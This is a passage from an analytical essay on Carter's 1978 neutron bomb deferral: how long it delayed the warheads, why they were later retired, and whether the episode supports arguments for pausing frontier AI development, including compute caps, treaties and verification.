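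A 2000 CIA report cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine supports part of this. It describes Soviet tests in the early 1980s intended to simulate the effects of an American neutron bomb. The tests produced a warhead with a yield of about a third of a kiloton. The magazine also mentions numerous accounts that China and Israel have tested and possess neutron bombs, but it gives no dates, so we can't use these accounts to judge whether the American decision affected either country.

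### How long the delay lasted

The delay to components was short. Production work restarted in October 1978, six months after the deferral. The tritium components may have taken longer, but if Carter told Strauss the truth, the plants were making them within 23 months. The interruption lasted a year if counted from the original halt in October 1977, but the deferral cannot have caused the first six months of it.

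The 40 months between Carter's statement and Reagan's approval overstates the delay to complete warheads, because the Army could not have had finished warheads in April 1978 whatever Carter had decided. Production engineering for the eight-inch shell continued until 1980, and the first shells appeared 33 months after work restarted. If Carter had approved production in April 1978 and the work had taken the same 33 months, the first shells would have appeared in about January 1981, six months earlier than they did.

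Six months may be too low an estimate of the delay. The plants could have worked faster with a firm order, and if Jackson was right that the parts were already at Pantex, only the president's permission was missing by 1981. The delay was probably between six and 40 months.

The Pentagon's lack of interest had already delayed a neutron warhead for Lance for longer than that. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the government cancelled two earlier designs, in 1964 and 1966. The Defense Department did not ask for another until 1976.

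The United States never deployed the neutron warheads in Europe, and the allies never again came as close to accepting them as they had in March 1978. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the allies' experience with Carter as one reason for their reluctance in 1981, alongside the dispute over the Pershing II and cruise missiles. That dispute might have kept the warheads out by itself, so the deferral was only part of the reason. An allied government could also have lifted the restriction in a crisis, and the warheads would have arrived the same day.

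Carter hardly slowed the production of components, but he helped to prevent deployment in Europe. Complete warheads are the fairest test of what he announced, because he said he was deferring "production of weapons", and a set of parts is not a weapon. No evidence suggests that anyone assembled a neutron warhead for Lance or the eight-inch gun while he was president. The deferral was therefore more than a gesture, but Carter made it easier to reverse by having the parts made while it lasted.

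### Why the warheads were retired

The Army began retiring its neutron shells for the eight-inch gun in the mid-1980s, before the Cold War ended. The 1978 deferral had helped keep the shells out of Europe, where the Army meant to fire them, and this presumably made them easier to give up. That link is speculative, and it does not explain why the other neutron warheads were retired.

The United States retired its neutron warheads because the Soviet threat receded. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the country would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, because a sudden Soviet invasion of Western Europe was "no longer a realistic threat". His order covered both fission and neutron warheads, so the neutron warheads would have been eliminated even if Carter had approved them in 1978 and the allies had accepted them. By September 1992 the Army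 had retired every Lance warhead and eight-inch nuclear shell, and in 2003 workers at Pantex dismantled the last of the shells.

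## Whether the episode shows that AI can be slowed

People who argue that governments could slow AI often point to technologies that someone held back, but they rarely point to the neutron bomb.

### Who cites the neutron bomb

The essay most often linked to the argument is *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) by Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop. Grace listed technologies that she guessed were valuable but that people had pursued far more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics. The entry on weapons reads: "Nuclear, biological, and maybe chemical weapons (or maybe these just aren't useful)". She said the list was partly inspired by a spreadsheet by Matthijs Maas, who researches AI governance, and by the language model GPT-3.

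AI Impacts keeps a longer list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, on its wiki. Its researchers have investigated three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They list "Various weapons (nuclear, chemical, biological, land mines, etc)" among the plausible cases they have not investigated, with the qualification "in some countries and at some times".

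Maas describes his list of about 160 candidates as preliminary, and many of them need further analysis. His examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) include radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered cruise missiles and a ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, but not the neutron bomb. Later writers have not added it either. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) cites limits on nuclear technologies, weapons of mass destruction and space weapons in general terms. The blogger natezsharpe, in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, cites biological weapons, atmospheric nuclear tests, nuclear weapons in space, early genetic engineering and human cloning.

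The exception is *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), in which Scharre and Lamberth survey attempts to restrict weapons from ancient India onwards and consider what they imply for military AI. In their summary table, they attribute a norm against deploying neutron bombs to "tacit cooperation between U.S. and USSR" and rate the result "successful".

That rating is partly right. They count restraint in deployment as success, and the Army never deployed its neutron warheads in Europe. But they do not mention that Reagan approved production in 1981. They also write that no country has openly pursued large numbers of neutron bombs, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 700 that the United States made after a public announcement. The word "cooperation" is also too generous, since Carter turned down the ban that Brezhnev offered.

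The neutron bomb deferral is the kind of precedent people cite in arguing for slowing AI, but it is not an established one. Anyone who wants to use it has to make the argument more or less from scratch.

### Technological inevitability

The lists are meant to counter technological inevitability, the view that somebody will eventually build any useful and feasible technology, whatever particular people decide. Grace quotes a careful version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His technological completion conjecture is that people will obtain all the "important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. Grace notes that Bostrom seems to reject the further conclusion that cutting funds for a dangerous field is futile.

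Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, argues that because states compete militarily and economically, those that turn down a powerful technology tend to lose to those that adopt it. He grants that over shorter periods people have a good deal of room to steer technology. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, sees less room. In *The Coming Wave* (2023) he argues that for general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy, "proliferation is the default". He notes that the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and that Japan's shoguns shut out the world for almost 300 years, but that both societies eventually had to accept what they had kept out.

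A single counterexample would refute the universal claim that a technology will be built "sooner or later", but the neutron bomb is a poor one because the United States built it after a delay of at most 40 months. It is also weak evidence against Bostrom's conjecture about basic capabilities. Fission warheads could already disable tank crews over a similar area, so the capability that the neutron bomb added was hardly a basic one.

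A better reply is that "sooner or later" leaves out how long the delay lasts, which is what people worried about AI care about. Writers who agree on the facts about Tokugawa Japan still cite it on both sides of this argument because they are answering different questions. Suleyman treats its isolation as a failure because it ended, while Scharre and Lamberth rate the shoguns' restrictions on firearms a success because they lasted about 250 years.

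Carter's decision does refute the narrower claim, often conflated with inevitability, that nobody can stop a weapon once it has money and momentum. By April 1978 Congress had provided the funds, Carter's senior advisers wanted the warhead, and the allies had a plan for accepting it. He stopped production anyway, without a treaty. But because the decision required only the president, Reagan could later reverse it on his own, and he did.

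### Counting cases

A long list of cases might make restraint look more likely, even if no single case settles the matter. Along these lines, Grace argues that slowing a technology out of caution is common. Maas thinks such lists are probably too short, because a technology that nobody built leaves little trace, and historians may assume that it could never have worked. Failures of arms control are much easier to remember.

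One objection to these lists is that their compilers went looking for favourable cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* finds its candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature. This is a sensible way to find cases to study, but it cannot show what share of tempting technologies people resist, because nobody has counted the ones they pursued. Maas's point about forgotten cases is a fair reply, but it shows only that the error could run in either direction, which is a reason to distrust any rate drawn from the lists.

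The neutron bomb adds a second problem, because whether it counts as a success depends on when it is judged. It would have looked like a success for restraint in 1979, a failure in 1982, and by 1992 a success again, for reasons that had almost nothing to do with Carter. If other entries are as mixed as this one, a count of 160 candidates overstates the evidence. Maas himself writes in Verfassungsblog that restraint seems to have come from real concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". In others, the people in charge thought the technology would not work or would cost too much, or they were fighting among themselves.

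### Whether Carter resisted a temptation

AI Impacts sets a stricter test than inclusion on a list. It defines a resisted technological temptation as a case in which someone could have hoped to gain "substantial value" from a technology but passed it up because of "concerns about downsides that wouldn't directly affect that actor".

The relevant value is what the neutron warhead was worth to the US government, on whose behalf Carter was acting. The government already had fission warheads for the same missile and gun, and by the Los Alamos figures the neutron warhead was no better at disabling tank crews. Its advantage was a smaller area of blast damage, which would mostly have benefited West German civilians. The United States would have gained mainly if Moscow had found the threat more believable, and Carter doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited. Grace's aside that such weapons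 may not be useful applies fairly strongly here.

AI Impacts has investigated cases with much more value at stake than the neutron bomb, such as geoengineering, which it values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year. Even so, its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls uncertainty about who could have captured the value "the biggest reason for doubt" that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. The same doubt applies to the neutron bomb.

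The next condition is that the actor did not pursue the technology. Carter let the plants make components but did not let them assemble complete warheads while he was president. AI Impacts includes actors who merely "showed hesitation or caution", so his temporary, partial halt qualifies.

The last condition is that the feared harm would fall on people other than the decision-maker. The opponents' fear meets this condition, because they thought the weapon would make nuclear war more likely, and Europeans would have been the first to die in one. But the case fails on a strict reading, because the evidence on Carter's motives points mostly to harm to himself. He was worried about his reputation, and he would not take the blame for a weapon that the allies declined to request.

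On a more generous reading, the neutron bomb qualifies as a weak temptation that Carter resisted for a while because other people had made giving in unpleasant. AI Impacts says its project is about when incentives can be overcome by "forces motivated by uninternalized downsides", and those forces need not be the decision-maker's own conscience. The cases the group has investigated work in much the same way, with regulators and ethics boards blocking a technology because they will be blamed if it goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well. European protesters turned a danger to themselves into a political problem for their governments, and Carter's demand for a public commitment passed that problem back to him.

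That is less flattering to Carter but more useful as a precedent. A campaign to slow AI would have poor prospects if it depended on leaders sacrificing their own interests, and a better chance if it changed those interests.

### How frontier AI differs

A precedent is more informative when people have similar reasons for building the two technologies and similar reasons for opposing them. For the neutron bomb and AI, the reasons for opposition are fairly similar, but the reasons for building them differ much more. Opponents of the neutron bomb feared a catastrophe that had not happened, and their campaign began with a newspaper story rather than an accident. Many people who want to pause AI also fear a future disaster more than any present harm.

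| | Neutron bomb, 1978 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | One government | Several competing companies |
| Funding | Appropriations by Congress | Mostly private, hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
| Commercial value | None | Very large, with profitable uses along the way |
| Substitutes | Existing fission warheads | Narrower AI tools, for some purposes |
| Rivals | A Soviet Union with little use for the weapon | Companies and states that want the same thing |
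| Allied consent | Needed for deployment in Europe | Not needed for training, though chips depend on foreign suppliers |
| Restarting | Quick, with the parts already made | Quick, if chips and methods keep improving |

In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas writes that past cases of unilateral restraint tended to involve a single institution that owned the technology, a long and uncertain development with no profitable uses along the way, or public aversion. He thinks these features are absent or weaker for AI. The neutron bomb had a single owner, no profitable uses and strong public aversion, which made it one of the easiest cases for restraint. Carter could halt it by withholding a certificate from Congress. No American official has comparable power over AI companies, which can pay for their own research.

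The most important difference between the neutron bomb and AI is their value. Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with its military value, and that the value usually counts for more. The neutron bomb seemed unusually horrible for a weapon that added so little to the existing arsenal. AI could raise the whole economy's output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds almost no record of governments regulating anything that might raise output tenfold, because few such technologies have ever existed. It concludes that regulation might delay AI's economic effects but probably would not hold growth to historical rates for several decades.

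Grace would answer that the benefits don't matter if the technology kills its owners. She argues that if everyone expected advanced AI to destroy the world, building it would be no more tempting than eating sand, and no treaty would be necessary. That is true, but companies and governments are not nearly confident enough that AI would destroy the world. Carter had no such belief about the neutron bomb either. He had a substitute, so he could say no without giving up nuclear defence in Europe. The nearest equivalent for AI is what Aguirre calls "Tool AI", systems that may be very capable but do not combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. If such tools could deliver most of what people want from AI, the AI case would look more like 1978, but it is unclear how much they would leave out.

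Allies had unusual leverage in 1978 because the Army wanted to station the warheads on their soil. AI developers do not need an ally's permission to train a model in the United States. But the Netherlands has a different kind of leverage today because, as Aguirre points out, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch advanced AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the great majority of the chips. A government that controlled such a supplier could hold up production itself, whereas the allies of 1978 could only refuse to host the finished weapon.

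The AI rivalry is also harder to manage than the one over the neutron bomb, which the Soviet Union could forgo with little loss. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* is more hopeful about followers. It notes that only the United States and France, of about ten nuclear-armed countries, developed nuclear weapons independently, and that cutting-edge work has not moved to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If AI were similar, a halt by the leaders would slow everyone else. France's test of a neutron bomb despite Carter's example is a small piece of evidence against relying on that.

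American leaders could build neutron warheads without deploying them, as Reagan did when he kept them out of Europe. AI developers may not have that option. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy or steal, and Aguirre warns that its owners would be under enormous pressure to use it. AI Impacts adds that one powerful system might endanger the whole world, in which case even restraint as effective as that over nuclear power would not be enough.

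### What a delay is worth

Grace argues that even a one-year pause would give some of the world's eight billion people another year to work on the problem, and that politics and public opinion can change quickly. On this view, a delay of six to 40 months, the range for the neutron warheads, would be a real achievement.

The neutron bomb deferral shows that events during a delay can also go the wrong way. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, American voters elected a president who favoured the weapon, and production became easier to approve than it had been in 1978. Carter had no plan for using the time beyond hoping that Moscow would hold back. Advocates of an AI pause plan to use it for safety research, and the episode provides little evidence about whether that research would use the time well.

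The episode is more informative about what happens when a pause ends. Some critics fear a "hardware overhang", in which chips keep improving during a pause and developers leap ahead as soon as it ends. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* answers "No", but the neutron bomb comes close to being one. Carter had paused only the last step, assembly, and the plants had gone on making components, so Weinberger could announce that assembly had begun a day after Reagan's approval.

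An AI pause could fail in the same way if it covered only large training runs. Aguirre, who proposes hard caps on the computation that goes into a model, acknowledges this weakness. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a developer would need only about a twentieth as much after 40 months, so a cap that was strict at first would have become loose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft meant to close this gap. It would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, and would forbid governments to fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. These restrictions would make restarting slower, but they go much further than Carter's deferral, and the neutron bomb case provides no evidence that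 governments would agree to them or could enforce them.

### Agreements with rivals

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development but has not become law (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, 2026). In early December Sanders again called for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech (Newsweek, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026).

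An American pause would raise the question of what China would do. Aguirre argues that the United States and China must first each decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence. Then an agreement with strong verification must assure each that the other is not cheating. He insists on the first stage because the record of preventing major powers from building something they strongly want "isn't great". Carter's deferral is an example of the first stage only, and the United States did not want the neutron bomb very strongly.

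Opponents of an AI treaty make a similar point about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that the treaty began with five nuclear powers and four more countries have since acquired nuclear weapons. Scharre and Lamberth count the same total of nine as a success, because many people at the time expected 25 to 30 within a few decades. Their argument is stronger, since the treaty should be judged against what would have happened without it. But a ban on superintelligence would have to bind the leaders in AI, whereas the treaty let the five leading nuclear powers keep their weapons.

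Unilateral restraint might still help by calming rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that other states might take extreme preventive action if they saw American AI as a severe enough threat, and that the United States could reduce this danger by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Carter's deferral was a weak demonstration of restraint. He openly kept the option of building the weapon, and Tass dismissed the deferral as a tactic. The Soviet government had no way to check whether a shell in an American depot contained its neutron components. Checking on AI could be even harder because, as AI Impacts notes, a data centre training a model may look much like one updating a search engine.

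Brezhnev's offer of a mutual ban failed for another reason. It would have left the Soviet advantage in tanks untouched. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers draw a similar lesson from the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The lesson is that rivals are unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. An American proposal to freeze AI while American companies are ahead would invite the same response from Beijing.
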